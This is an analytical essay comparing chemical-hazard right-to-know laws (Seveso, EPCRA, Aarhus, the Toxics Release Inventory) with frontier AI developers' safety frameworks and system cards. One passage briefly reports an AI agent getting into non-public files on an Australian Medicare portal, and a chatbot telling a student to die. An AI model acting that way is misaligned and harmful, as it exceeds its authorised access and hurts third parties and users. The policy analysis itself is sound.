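# Community right-to-know duties and public disclosure of frontier AI risk

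## What right-to-know duties are for, and how frontier AI safety is published

A right-to-know duty is a legal duty to give people information about a hazard they are exposed to. The best-known examples concern chemical plants. Europe's rules are named after Seveso, the Italian town contaminated by a chemical accident in 1976. The United States passed its Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA) in 1986 in response to the gas disaster at Bhopal in India, according to *What is EPCRA?*, a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page. Under both sets of rules, people who live near a plant can learn which dangerous substances it holds. In Europe, people who live near the most hazardous sites must also receive instructions on what to do in an accident, without having to ask.

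The companies that build the most capable AI models also publish safety documents on their websites, describing which severe risks they test for, what the tests showed and what safeguards they use. Much of this began voluntarily, and newer laws require some of it. The documents resemble chemical safety disclosures in many ways, but one large difference is that the people an AI model might harm can't be identified by drawing a circle on a map.

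### Labels, files and regulators

Several other kinds of legal disclosure resemble right-to-know duties but work differently. Product labelling, for example, informs buyers, who can decline to buy the product. The US Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 required accurate labels on packaged food sold across state lines, as Fung, Graham and Weil recount in *An Unlikely Policy Innovation*, a chapter of their book *Full Disclosure*. People living downwind of a chlorine tank have no such choice, because the risk they face doesn't come from anything they bought.

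Freedom-of-information law opens the government's own files. The US Freedom of Information Act of 1966 gives "any person" a right to agency records, subject to nine exemptions. It creates no new facts, though, and if no agency holds a figure there is nothing to request. Laws on hazard disclosure make companies compile the figures in the first place, and Fung, Graham and Weil note that the results have sometimes been news even to the company that collected them. (Their vocabulary can confuse. They keep "right-to-know" mainly for open-government laws and call hazard disclosure "targeted transparency". The American chemical statute uses "right-to-know" for hazard disclosure, and that is the sense here.)

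Companies also give some information only to their regulators. *Information to the public and Major Accident Hazards*, a discussion paper for a workshop on plant inspections, compares two duties in Seveso III, the current European directive on chemical accidents. After a major accident, Article 16 requires the operator to inform the authority, and Article 17 requires the authority to inform the people likely to be affected. The EU's AI Act has only the first of these duties for serious incidents caused by high-risk AI systems. The provider must tell the market surveillance authorities but need not tell the public, as Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) observe in *Whose Risks Count?*, a comparison of AI incidents with companies' securities filings.

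### Telling people, and waiting for them to ask

Disclosure can be active, reaching people without their asking, or on request, going only to those who ask. The *Aarhus Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* (1998), a treaty on environmental matters that the EU and its member states have written into their own law, makes the distinction most clearly. Under Article 4, anyone may request environmental information from a public authority without giving a reason, and the authority has a month to answer, or two if the request is large or complicated. Article 5 covers active disclosure. If there is an imminent threat to health or the environment, authorities must immediately give the members of the public who may be affected any information that could help people prevent or limit the harm.

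Seveso III uses both methods for its upper-tier establishments, the sites holding enough dangerous substances to fall under the stricter duties. Neighbours automatically receive safety instructions. The authority releases the full safety report, which can run to many files, only on request and may edit it first.

People who might seem to need a right to request information can largely leave it unused. Fifteen years after the Freedom of Information Act passed, a government audit that Fung, Graham and Weil cite found that businesses made 82 percent of requests, mostly to learn about other businesses. The press made 9 percent, and individuals and public interest groups together made 1 percent. These figures cover all kinds of government records, so they are weak evidence of how a worried neighbour of a refinery would behave. Still, they are a reason not to assume that people are informed because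 they have a right to ask.

Anyone can read a web page without filing a request, and Hafen (2025), in a report for the European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental groups, counts online databases as active publication. But a web page reaches only people who look for it. Seveso III requires basic information on every covered site to be permanently available, including electronically. Some countries built a central national website for this, while others left the job to the operators. The *Information to the public and Major Accident Hazards* paper says that finding the right page on an operator's site "can be a challenge". Web publication therefore falls somewhere between active publication and disclosure on request.

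### Four uses and five questions

People use hazard information to protect themselves, plan for emergencies, put pressure on the operator, and bring legal or political claims. No statute sorts its duties this way, but these four categories make it possible to compare chemical and AI regimes, which otherwise share little vocabulary.

If a plant releases toxic gas, a family that has read the plant's leaflet recognises the siren, goes indoors and shuts the windows instead of getting into the car. This kind of self-protection depends on the family having the instructions before the accident.

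The fire service needs different facts. Under EPCRA, a facility sends its chemical inventory to the local fire department, a state or tribal commission, and the Local Emergency Planning Committee (LEPC), which writes the area's emergency plan. Fire crews can then find out which chemicals are on the site before they respond to a call there.

Public pressure works more slowly. Residents who learn that a waterworks stores chlorine gas can campaign for a disinfection process that doesn't use it, and managers who expect a campaign may act before it starts. Something like this happened in the United States before companies had filed any reports under the toxic-release provisions of the 1986 law. Executives of some large firms promised to cut their pollution by as much as 90 percent, and Fung, Graham and Weil attribute the promises to the mere anticipation of bad publicity.

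EPCRA provides for civil actions, so a resident can sue a plant for failing to file its inventory. After an accident, an injured neighbour's lawyer can use a filed inventory to show what the operator had on site. Claims can also be political, such as an objection to a new plant. Seveso III gives the public concerned a right to be heard before the authority decides on the plant.

These uses differ in how many people need the information. Sheltering indoors helps only those who know to do it, so every household needs to be told. An emergency plan requires only a modest number of officials to be informed. A campaign can start with one journalist or one retired chemist, and a lawsuit with one plaintiff. Hafen argues that authorities should never withhold data merely because it is technical, since the public includes scientists, lawyers and geographers who can work with raw data. That seems right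 for campaigns and lawsuits, but raw data does not help a household that needs to know what to do during a gas release.

Five questions apply to each of the regimes that follow:

1. Who gets the information?
2. What do they learn from it?
3. Do they have to ask for it?
4. Who checks it?
5. What can they do with it?

Checking a disclosure means checking both that the information is right and that it reached the public. Seveso inspectors must establish that the operator or the authority has supplied the information to the public. *Information to the public and Major Accident Hazards* proposes that they also examine whether the content is adequate and the presentation appropriate, because a leaflet can meet the legal requirements without informing its readers.

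### What frontier AI developers publish

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can write software, answer questions on almost any subject and operate a computer. Each law that regulates frontier developers sets its own threshold for which companies it covers.

A safety framework is a published document in which a developer sets out which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when its models reach given levels of capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The names vary ("preparedness framework", "responsible scaling policy", "frontier safety framework"), but the core is usually a set of if-then rules that require the company to have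 a matching safeguard in place if a model proves capable of something dangerous. Anthropic (2026), for instance, has a threshold for models that would be of real help to a person with only basic technical training trying to make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. It treats its Claude Sonnet 5.5 model as having reached that threshold, and so releases it with automated filters designed to detect and block requests for that kind of help.

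A framework covers a company's models in general, while a system card covers a particular model. The developer publishes the card with the model and describes in it the tests it ran, the risks it knows of and the safeguards it added. Some companies use the older term "model card". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats the two terms as nearly interchangeable in practice, although strictly a system includes the filters and other machinery around the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows why the distinction exists. Both are configurations of the same underlying model with different levels of safeguards, so the risk to outsiders depends on which one somebody is running. The version for general use has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

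Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) distinguishes this from development, when engineers are still building the tool. A model is deployed once it is doing useful work for the company. The internal version may also have more access to company systems than the public one. An internal research system might be able to run code on the company's servers, for example, while an external chatbot cannot. Staff also often work with "helpful-only" versions, which developers design to comply with any request.

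Such periods of private use seem to be common. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the models that companies appear to have used internally before release, and notes that some internal models may never be released. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) define internal deployment more broadly, by task, and include models already on sale if the developer also uses them for privileged work such as AI research or maintaining its core infrastructure. They argue that policymakers and the public currently see too little of this work to measure its risks. Companies normally publish a system card when they release a model, so they can use a powerful model internally for some time before outsiders have a card to read.

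### Who is exposed

The exposed public consists of the people whom a hazard could harm, whether or not they use the product or live near the site. For a chemical plant, they are identified mainly by distance. Engineers estimate how far a release could spread, and planners look at who lives, studies or works inside that area. The result is never exact, and *Information to the public and Major Accident Hazards* accepts that an authority may miss some people outside the fence. But the authority knows roughly where to look for them.

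Some AI harms are local in the same way. After one of Cruise's driverless taxis had an accident in October 2023, the company recalled the software of all 950 of its vehicles. The people at risk from those vehicles were the ones sharing the road with them. Other harms fall on one identifiable user. In November 2024, as Allmendinger and colleagues recount, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. These examples don't show what share of AI harm is like this.

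Many other cases have no such boundary. If somebody uses a model to help make a biological weapon, the weapon can harm people who have never heard of the model. AI agents, which are models that take actions such as running code, can get into strangers' computers. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker 2026) reports that in June 2026 an agent from OpenAI, an American company, got into non-public files on the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal. Harm can also reach people who depend on a service indirectly. In the same month as the Gemini exchange, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent, which threatened their revenue and therefore press freedom. Search ranking is a different technology from a frontier model, but frontier models can cause indirect harm in the same way. Allmendinger and colleagues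 review research on AI incidents, which finds that the people harmed are often third parties, groups or society at large rather than the system's users.

The web seems to suit a public like that, because a reader in Ankara or Canberra can open the same system card as a reader in San Francisco. The *Aarhus Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* already bars discrimination in access by citizenship, nationality or domicile. Its duty to warn is more demanding, because an authority has to work out whom a threat may affect and get the warning to them.

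A document can do some good even if not everyone reads it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) bases its case for public-facing transparency on the joint efforts of governments, media, civil society and academic researchers, and a chemical campaign relies on much the same groups. But a household that never got its leaflet can complain, and an inspector can investigate. Publishing on the web reaches everyone in principle, but the developer owes the information to no one in particular, so a household that never came across the page gives an inspector nothing to investigate and has no grounds for complaint. Allmendinger and colleagues also point out that harms to the public at large rarely give any individual a claim against the company.

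## Seveso and Europe's duty to inform people near hazardous plants

At about 12:37 on Saturday 10 July 1976, a safety disc burst on a reactor at the ICMESA chemical works in Meda, north of Milan. Maintenance staff heard a whistling sound and saw vapour coming from a roof vent, according to *Icmesa chemical company, Seveso, Italy. 10th July 1976*, a case study by HSE, the British workplace safety regulator. The release lasted about twenty minutes. A white cloud drifted off the site towards the town of Seveso, carrying a small amount of TCDD, a highly toxic dioxin.

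A United Nations University chronology sets out who learned what each day. On Sunday, ICMESA's managers told the local authorities that a cloud of herbicide had escaped, that it might contain other toxic substances, and that the authorities should warn the population. On Monday, people living nearby heard that they shouldn't eat vegetables from their gardens. By Wednesday, children had skin symptoms and small animals were dying. ICMESA belonged to Givaudan, a subsidiary of the Swiss company Roche. Roche later said that a Givaudan director had told ICMESA that Wednesday that the samples contained dioxin. Nobody passed this information on to the authorities. On Friday, with 13 children in hospital, ICMESA's managers still said they did not know what the substance was.

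Givaudan admitted to the local authorities on 19 July that the release contained dioxin, although Roche's account dates the announcement to 17 July. The mayor of Seveso first heard about the dioxin from a television journalist on 20 July. The health officer confirmed it that evening, but the officials withheld it from a meeting in the town hall that night. The first public meeting was held on 24 July, and the first evacuation, of 225 people, followed on 26 July, sixteen days after the release.

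The company had its laboratory result for about five days before it told the authorities, who then took another week to begin the evacuation. A law that bound only the company or only the authorities would have left the other's delay in place. The Monday warning about vegetables was still useful, because people could follow it without knowing what was in the cloud.

### Four versions of the duty

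The European Community adopted its first Seveso directive in 1982. Article 8 required member states to inform people liable to be affected by a major accident about safety measures and how to behave if one occurred. Member states had to do this "in an appropriate manner", but the article did not specify how often, what the information had to contain, or whether people might have to ask for it.

A 1988 amendment, adopted after Bhopal and a 1986 chemical warehouse fire in Basel, required that people receive the information without having to request it. Member states had to repeat and update it at appropriate intervals and make it publicly available. A new annex listed the minimum contents.

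The second directive, *Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1996), moved the duty to Article 13, with an annex of eleven items, and allowed at most five years between mailings. It also opened the safety report to the public. In this report, the operator of an upper-tier establishment analyses possible accidents at the site and explains how it prevents them.

Seveso III, the 2012 directive, has applied since June 2015. Its Article 14 extended the requirement for basic public information to cover lower-tier sites, which hold smaller quantities of dangerous substances, and required that the information be available electronically. Durling, Gaskarth and colleagues, who were officials at the British regulators, point out in *Developing options for providing COMAH site information to the public* that under the 1996 directive a paper register open only in office hours had been enough. COMAH (Control of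 Major Accident Hazards) is the British name for the Seveso rules.

The United Nations University account includes a thought experiment about whether disclosure rules would have helped in 1976. It concludes that the public would probably have known about the dioxin sooner and that a faster evacuation would have reduced exposure, but that the dread and stigma would have been much the same. Roche promised within five weeks to cover the costs of the damage, and the account attributes much of the town's recovery to that speed. It speculates that a company that had complied with a disclosure law might instead have fought the claims, on legal advice that compliance reduced its liability. This possibility is a reason to doubt that more disclosure always leaves an injured neighbour in a stronger position.

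### What every site publishes and what upper-tier sites send

Under Article 14(1), member states must keep the basic information on every Seveso site up to date as well as permanently available. Annex V, *Items of information to the public as provided for in Article 14(1)*, lists seven items:

1. the operator's name and the site's full address;
2. confirmation that the site falls under the Seveso rules and has filed its notification or safety report;
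3. a simple explanation of what the site does;
4. the substances that could cause a major accident, by common name or in some cases only by generic name or hazard class, with their main dangers in simple terms;
5. how the public will receive a warning, and how to behave in a major accident, or where to find that online;
6. the date of the last inspection visit, and where to ask for more about it;
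7. where to get further information.

Annex V requires four more items of information for upper-tier establishments. The first is a description of the hazards and their possible effects on health and the environment, with a summary of the main accident scenarios and the measures to control them. The second is confirmation that the operator must make adequate arrangements on site, including liaison with the emergency services. The third is the relevant parts of the external emergency plan, which is the authorities' plan for the area outside the site, and advice to follow the emergency services' instructions. The fourth, where it applies, is a statement that an accident could have effects across a border. Annex V doesn't require quantities or the distance a release could travel, a kind of worst-case figure that American law first required and then restricted.

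All of that can be published on a website. The stronger duty, in paragraph 2(a) of Article 14 (*Information to the public*), applies only to upper-tier establishments. Everyone likely to be affected by a major accident must regularly receive clear and intelligible information on safety measures and on what to do, in the most appropriate form and without having to request it. The information must include at least the Annex V items. It must also go to schools, hospitals and other places of public use, and to neighbouring plants close enough for an accident at one to set off an accident at the other. Member states must ensure that it is sent at least every five years, and must review it periodically and update it where necessary.

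The directive doesn't prescribe the instructions, which depend on the hazard and the local plan. Around 2001, British operators typically gave nearby homes a leaflet with basic advice on what to do in an incident, including tuning in to the local radio station for more information. Durling and colleagues wondered whether residents would by now expect the information on Twitter.

Formally the duty falls on the member state, and each state decides who publishes the information. Struckl and Wood (2024) compared these arrangements in *Good Practice Report*, written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, after a series of workshops with inspectors. The operator alone published the information in 8 of 25 countries, the operator and an authority shared the job in 6, and only authorities did it in 11.

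Somebody must also decide who is "likely to be affected". The usual method is to take an accident scenario, calculate how far its effects would reach, and count the people who could be inside that zone. In about two-thirds of the countries, the operator supplies the estimate. Authorities commonly choose what Struckl and Wood call the "most conceivable worst case", an accident that is unlikely but plausible, rather than the most extreme event physically possible. People who live outside the zone may therefore face some risk but get no leaflet. The zone can also span several municipalities, whose authorities then have to cooperate to reach everyone in it.

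The duty to inform can cross national borders. Under Article 14(3), a member state with an upper-tier establishment that could harm people in another member state must provide enough information for that state to inform its own residents and plan for emergencies. This is the closest the directive comes to informing people at risk in another country. The arrangement works because the two governments can identify which towns are at risk and are bound by the same law.

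### Rights that don't depend on an address

Seveso III takes much of its approach to public access to information from the Aarhus Convention, the 1998 treaty on environmental information. Article 5(1)(c) of the convention requires warnings of imminent threats. Article 3(9) bans discrimination by citizenship, nationality or domicile, and protects organisations wherever they have their registered seat. A Brazilian researcher can therefore ask a German authority for a safety report on the same terms as somebody who lives beside the plant.

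The convention binds only its parties, which are the European Union and individual states, mostly in Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia. The United States, Canada and Russia have not joined. Within the parties, its duties apply to "public authorities", meaning governments at every level and bodies that perform public functions or provide public environmental services under government control. The definition does not cover courts, legislatures or ordinary chemical companies.

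The duty to warn in Article 5(1)(c) of the Aarhus Convention covers only information "held by a public authority". During the days when Givaudan knew about the dioxin at Seveso and the mayor did not, the mayor would have had nothing to pass on. The convention therefore needs a second rule that makes companies report to authorities. For major chemical accidents, that rule is Article 16 of Seveso III. Article 17 then requires the authority to pass the information on, but, as *Information to the public and Major Accident Hazards* points out, it sets no deadline.

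### Safety reports and the grounds for withholding them

The public has a right to request an upper-tier establishment's safety report and its inventory of dangerous substances. Article 22(3) allows the authority to withhold parts of either, at the operator's request or on its own initiative, but only on grounds in the EU's 2003 directive on public access to environmental information. These include public security, national defence, commercial confidentiality and personal data. The 2003 directive also requires authorities to read the exceptions narrowly and to weigh the public interest in disclosure in each case. An authority that withholds information must still release an amended report, such as a non-technical summary, with at least general information about the hazards and their possible effects on people and the environment.

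Keeping both a full and a public version of a very large safety report is hard work. *Information to the public and Major Accident Hazards* warns that the public version may let a sensitive detail through or cut so much that nobody can follow what is left. The paper also raises a concern about putting safety reports online, because the most interested reader may be a competitor or a criminal on the other side of the world. That concern makes access regardless of where people live look less attractive.

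Countries differ in what they disclose. Struckl and Wood found at least one that published nothing electronically, citing security. Jennifer D. (2026) explains in *Seveso* that France has sorted Seveso information into three levels of access since a government instruction of 12 September 2023, and that the prefect, the state's representative in each department, can refuse some requests.

Britain went furthest in withholding safety reports. Its regulators had set up public registers under the 1996 directive, but kept the reports off them while the government worked out what to exclude for security reasons. In November 2001, a few weeks after the September 11 attacks, the government ordered the regulators to keep every safety report off the registers. The order was still in force more than a decade later, when Durling and colleagues were preparing for Seveso III. They write that because the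 order covered every report, ministers, regulators and companies never had to decide which details were dangerous. Some operators hadn't marked their commercial secrets, since the public wasn't going to see the reports.

The European Commission objected to the blanket rule. It told the British government that the order would be unacceptable after the new directive took effect in June 2015, although authorities could still withhold some information case by case. According to Durling and colleagues, the Commission and most member states thought the public's right to know about major hazard sites generally outweighed the security worries.

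Ending the order meant deciding which details a terrorist could use. The government's guidance listed site descriptions, specifics about substances, volumes stored, staffing levels, emergency procedures and the consequences of accident scenarios. Neighbours need much of this information. Annex V requires a summary of the scenarios and relevant parts of the emergency plan, so the regulators could argue only about how much detail to give.

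They tested the problem by drafting plain-language summaries for nine real sites. Those drafts were confidential, so they also wrote one they could show to anyone, for a fictional plant called the Long Established Chemical Company of Bigtown. The summaries were six to eight pages long and covered the site's history, its activities and substances, the main accident scenarios and controls, and the emergency arrangements.

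The regulator's ordinary planning map for Bigtown shows three rings around a plant. The curve of the innermost ring reveals that a major accident could start at two particular points on the site, which would be useful to an attacker. The rings also confuse residents, because they can include one side of a street and leave out the other, or cut a school in half. For the public version, the regulator redrew the outer line to take in whole streets and leave out an empty riverbank. The new map made it clearer to residents whether they were inside the zone, and it no longer revealed the two points.

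Naming the substances caused more trouble, because the government wanted categories such as "flammable gas" or "acute toxic" instead of names like hydrogen or methanol. Durling and colleagues saw some sense in this, since names such as piperidine mean little to most people and the category conveys the danger. The category is enough for a household deciding whether to shut the windows, but a local chemist who wants to argue that the plant could use something safer needs the name. In October 2013, the officials running the British project accepted a version of this point. They decided that the summaries contained too little to replace a safety report, so anyone who asked for a report would have to get the report itself, with the sensitive parts removed.

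### Whether the information reaches people

Reported compliance is high. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) counts 11,059 Seveso sites in the EU in 2022, about 43 percent of them upper-tier, the more hazardous category. The Annex V information was permanently available for 96 percent of all sites. Instructions on safety and behaviour were "actively made available" around 96 percent of upper-tier sites, up from 91 percent in the previous reporting period. The remaining 4 percent would be roughly 190 upper-tier sites.

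The share of upper-tier establishments has risen since 2012 to 2014, when it was 81 percent, according to the European Commission's report on 2015 to 2018. The same report found that 11 of the then 28 member states did not fully comply with the duty to keep the Annex V information permanently available, even if people could get it on request. The Commission opened or prepared legal proceedings against states that had written the duty into national law incorrectly.

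These percentages deserve some caution because each member state reports on itself, and the Commission found mistakes in some of the returns. A bigger problem is that it's unclear what "actively" covers. When the Commission asked how states kept the safety instructions available, 22 named the internet and 5 named leaflets. A website satisfies Article 14(1), but Article 14(2)(a) requires delivery. The figures don't show how many of the 96 percent delivered anything to people's homes.

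Leaflets have drawbacks too. Struckl and Wood note that someone has to decide how far to distribute them and make sure they arrive, and that leaving them at the site entrance isn't very effective. Websites don't reach people who are only passing through, such as the crowd at a sports ground.

Nearly all the countries at the Joint Research Centre's workshops said they did not actively verify that people had read and understood the information, and the directive doesn't require them to. Inspectors must confirm that the information has gone out, and where operators upload it to a national website, the upload itself counts as compliance. None of the countries described a specific check that the safety instructions were "clear and intelligible", although the law uses those words. Technical experts generally write the texts, and Struckl and Wood doubt that the public can follow them.

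Their guidance for inspectors suggests working with people whom residents already trust, such as doctors and teachers, and using local events and open days to remind people what to do. It also recommends sending the upper-tier instructions to people near lower-tier sites, since a plant's legal category does not protect its neighbours from a gas cloud. None of this is compulsory. Struckl and Wood say the obstacle is that most people take little interest in a nearby hazard until there is a bad smell, a planning dispute or an accident.

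There is little research on the leaflets themselves. *Communication about environmental health risks*, a 2010 review of studies, describes a Dutch trial prompted by the Seveso duty. Every household in an area near hazardous plants received a letter, signed by the mayor and the plant's director, and a card with emergency instructions. Residents who ticked a box could get more information at a public meeting. The researchers interviewed people before and after the campaign in one of the two communities, but they measured only the effect of the campaign as a whole, so the trial can't separate the effect of the card, the part closest to what Article 14 requires, from the effects of the letter and the meeting.

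A leaflet's instruction to wait for word from the emergency services also depends on those services having practised. Authorities must test external emergency plans at least every three years, but in 2022 they had not done so for 21 percent of the plans, which member states mostly blamed on the pandemic. The public has a right to comment on these plans when the authority draws them up. But if an authority decides that a site doesn't need a plan, the directive doesn't oblige it to tell the neighbours.

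In July 2026 a false alarm went off at the Barclay Crop Protection plant, a Seveso site near Mulhuddart in west Dublin. The Irish Times' *Chemical company apologises for false critical incident alarm* (2026) reports that residents spent the night worrying about a toxic release and called for better communication. Lanigan (2026) reports in *Residents near D15's "Chemical Hill" want better information about emergency alerts* that some of them didn't know what the alarm was, what it meant or how to find out more. This one case doesn't show how common the problem is across Europe. But the Annex V list for sites of every tier includes how the public will be warned, so either that information was missing or it had never reached the people who heard the alarm.

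## The US right-to-know law of 1986 and what its disclosures changed

The US law followed accidents at two Union Carbide plants. On 2 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, escaped from the company's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. EPA's *EPCRA Milestones Through the Years (Text Version)* puts the toll at 3,800 people killed and tens of thousands injured, though another EPA page puts it at more than 2,000 killed or severely injured. On 11 August 1985, the second plant, at Institute, West Virginia, released a cloud of chemicals used to make a different pesticide, injuring six workers and sending more than a hundred residents to hospital.

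Opinion around Institute was divided. Thirty people sued for $88 million in damages, while hundreds marched in support of the company. The federal workplace safety regulator proposed fines of $32,100, then agreed to accept $4,400 if Union Carbide bought an accident simulator to train its workers. The company spent $5 million on better safety systems, but two more leaks occurred in February 1990.

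Congress was also responding to an older campaign about everyday pollution. According to EPA's *What is the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) Program*, workers and communities in several states were already demanding information about hazardous materials, and environmental groups wanted to know which toxic chemicals were leaving factories "beyond the fence line". One part of the Act of October 1986 prepares communities for accidents, and another requires publication of what factories release in an ordinary year. Almost all the evidence on whether disclosure changed anything comes from the second part.

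### One factory's filings

A hypothetical factory with 40 employees keeps a tank of chlorine and uses 30,000 pounds of it a year. Chlorine is on EPA's list of "extremely hazardous substances", chemicals that can harm people after only a short exposure. According to EPA's *Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA) Local Emergency Planning Requirements*, once the factory holds more than the threshold amount, it has 60 days to notify the State Emergency Response Commission, which the governor designates, and the Local Emergency Planning Committee (LEPC), which the commission appoints for each planning district. The factory must also name an emergency coordinator.

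The LEPC's plan sets out response procedures, evacuation routes and training for first responders, according to *The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA)* (Schierow, 2009), a summary written for Congress. The committee can require the factory to supply any further information it needs to write the plan. According to EPA, the committee must include elected officials, police, firefighters, health and hospital staff, representatives of the facilities, and people from community groups and the media.

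Sections 311 and 312 cover the hazardous chemicals on the site. The factory sends the LEPC, the state commission and the fire department a safety data sheet for each chemical, or a list of the chemicals, once unless something significant changes. Every year it also files an inventory with the largest amount of each chemical present during the year, the average daily amount and the general location on the site. Officials call the detailed version of this inventory a Tier II report.

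Section 313 created the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI). The original rules applied to manufacturers with at least ten full-time employees that used 10,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or made or processed 25,000 pounds of it. The invented factory therefore has to report to EPA and the state how much chlorine it released to air, land and water, how much it sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal, and the maximum amount it had on site. EPA puts all the reports in a public database. For the first deadline, in July 1988, more than 19,000 factories filed over 74,000 reports, each covering one chemical. EPA published its first national summary in June 1989.

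Section 304 requires a factory to immediately tell state and local officials about any release above a set quantity, such as chlorine escaping through a failed valve, and to send a written follow-up later. In most places the factory calls a state hotline or 911. The report doesn't go to neighbours, who depend on officials to warn them. In 2018 Congress also required that local water systems be told promptly of a release that might reach their source water, and allowed them to see the chemical inventories in advance.

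A resident two streets away can find the factory's TRI report on the chlorine online without asking anyone. To see the inventory, they normally have to write to the LEPC or the state commission, so they need to know that the factory exists and that one of these bodies holds a file on it. Section 324 makes the emergency plan, the data sheets, the inventories and the follow-up notices available to the public, but these sections don't require anyone to send residents instructions, as Seveso III does for upper-tier establishments.

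The only thing a factory can withhold from residents is the specific identity of a chemical, which Section 322 allows it to keep as a trade secret if it justifies the claim to EPA. Section 323 makes an exception for health professionals who need the name to diagnose or treat someone exposed to the chemical.

Regulators and citizens can both enforce the Act. In 1994 EPA reached a $1.56 million settlement with Ashland Petroleum over alleged failures to report releases. The company paid $312,000 in cash and put the rest into environmental projects. Section 326 lets citizens sue a facility that fails to file reports, as well as EPA, a governor or a state commission that neglects its own duties. *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities* (Bui and Mayer, 2003) found that in the vast majority of resolved cases connected with the TRI, communities had sued plants for not reporting.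 It found little evidence that anyone had successfully used the reported figures in litigation over the pollution itself.

### Share prices and the fall in reported releases

Between 1988 and 1999, the releases that factories reported to the TRI fell by 43 percent. *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* (Cohen, 2001) gave the programme much of the credit, saying it led to a significant voluntary decrease beyond what the law required. EPA has held a similar view. But nobody collected comparable figures before 1987, so the fall cannot be compared with an earlier trend. Researchers have had to look for indirect signs that somebody reacted to the data and that companies responded to that reaction.

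*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) examined how investors reacted to the first public release of the data, in June 1989, using share prices, which reflect such reactions within hours. Its method, called an event study, predicts a company's share return on the day of the news from how its shares have usually moved with the market. The difference between the actual and predicted returns is the "abnormal return". Companies in the TRI had negative abnormal returns that day, equivalent to an average loss of $4.1 million in share value. Newspapers were also more likely to write about a company's releases if its figures were high.

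The result, if right, shows that the figures gave investors new information, but not that any company went on to pollute less. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, followed the companies whose shares had fallen furthest and found that they later cut their emissions by more than others in their industries. This is the best direct link between the publication of the data and a change in behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the loss in share value caused the cuts. Investors may have sold shares in companies they expected to face lawsuits or tighter regulation, in which case the lawsuits or regulation could explain both the fall in price and the later cuts.

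The share-price studies also have a more technical problem. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, points out that every company's TRI data came out on the same day. In many event studies, companies' news arrives on different dates, so unrelated shocks tend to average out. With a shared date they may not, and any other news that hurt polluting industries that day would look like a reaction to the TRI.

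The usual formula for the margin of error assumes that the companies' abnormal returns are independent. If the abnormal returns of 100 companies have the same variance and a correlation of only 0.1 with one another, the true standard error of their average is about 3.3 times what the formula gives, so a result that looked decisive could be well within the range of chance.

Bui corrected for the shared date in a sample of about 106 petroleum companies, only some of which reported to the TRI, and found almost no statistically significant abnormal returns in either group. The sample covers one industry, so it doesn't overturn Hamilton's result for all companies. Markets may also treat industries differently. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* reports that investors rewarded electric utilities for reducing emissions but didn't penalise increases, while in the chemical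 industry they penalised increases but didn't reward reductions.

Share prices can't be the only mechanism. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel studied how thousands of establishments responded when EPA added hundreds of chemicals to the list they had to report. Establishments that improved faster tended to be smaller than average, close to their company's headquarters and owned by private firms. Private firms have no publicly traded shares, so something else must have pushed them to improve.

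### What refineries were responding to

Bui's main study matched the TRI reports of American oil refineries with confidential census data on what each refinery bought, produced and spent on pollution control. Toxic air releases from refineries fell by about 40 percent between 1988 and 1995, even though total output rose. Refineries also shifted their mix of products towards petrol and jet fuel, which should have increased toxic releases.

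Regulation of other pollutants was the better explanation. The Clean Air Act already limited ordinary air pollutants such as sulphur dioxide and particulates, and equipment that controls these can also capture toxic chemicals. Toxic releases were lower at refineries that spent more on controlling ordinary air pollution. They also depended on whether a refinery's county had failed national air-quality standards, because such counties face stricter rules. Part of the decline credited to disclosure therefore seems to have been a by-product of limits on ordinary pollutants.

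The study did find that refineries released less toxic pollution for their size in states that had set numerical targets for reducing TRI chemicals. Bui concludes that the most probable way for disclosure to have made refineries cleaner is through state and local governments, which used the data to make stricter rules. The finding comes from comparing states rather than from an experiment, and states that adopt such targets may differ in other ways. Even so, this is a plausible explanation of how a database that few residents read could affect a refinery.

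A study of toxic releases would be stronger with data from before the disclosure duty, but the first data arrived with the duty itself. Researchers had earlier data for drinking water. In 1996 Congress required water suppliers to give their customers an annual report on contaminants and violations, and regulators already had records of violations from previous years. *The impacts of the "right to know"* could therefore examine 517 Massachusetts water systems from 1990 to 2003, before and after the change.

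### House prices near polluting plants

If residents paid attention to the TRI, homes near heavily polluting plants should have lost value when the figures came out and gained value as releases fell. Bui and Mayer tested this in Massachusetts, using price indexes for 247 ZIP codes based on repeat sales of the same houses. This let them compare each area with itself over time, which is better than comparing dirty neighbourhoods with clean ones because homes near factories may be cheap for reasons unrelated to toxic chemicals. Prices were linked to releases across neighbourhoods, but the link disappeared when the study compared changes in prices with changes in releases.

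Bui and Mayer found no significant effect on house prices when the data were first published, and almost none from later changes in releases. They could rule out, with 95 percent confidence, that a large fall in releases (one standard deviation) raised prices by more than half a percent. They also tried adding pollution from surrounding towns, examining smelly chemicals separately, and looking only at places where many people read newspapers. Only one of the many results was positive. When they included surrounding towns, a large fall in releases of cancer-causing chemicals was associated with a rise in prices of about 0.2 percent over four years.

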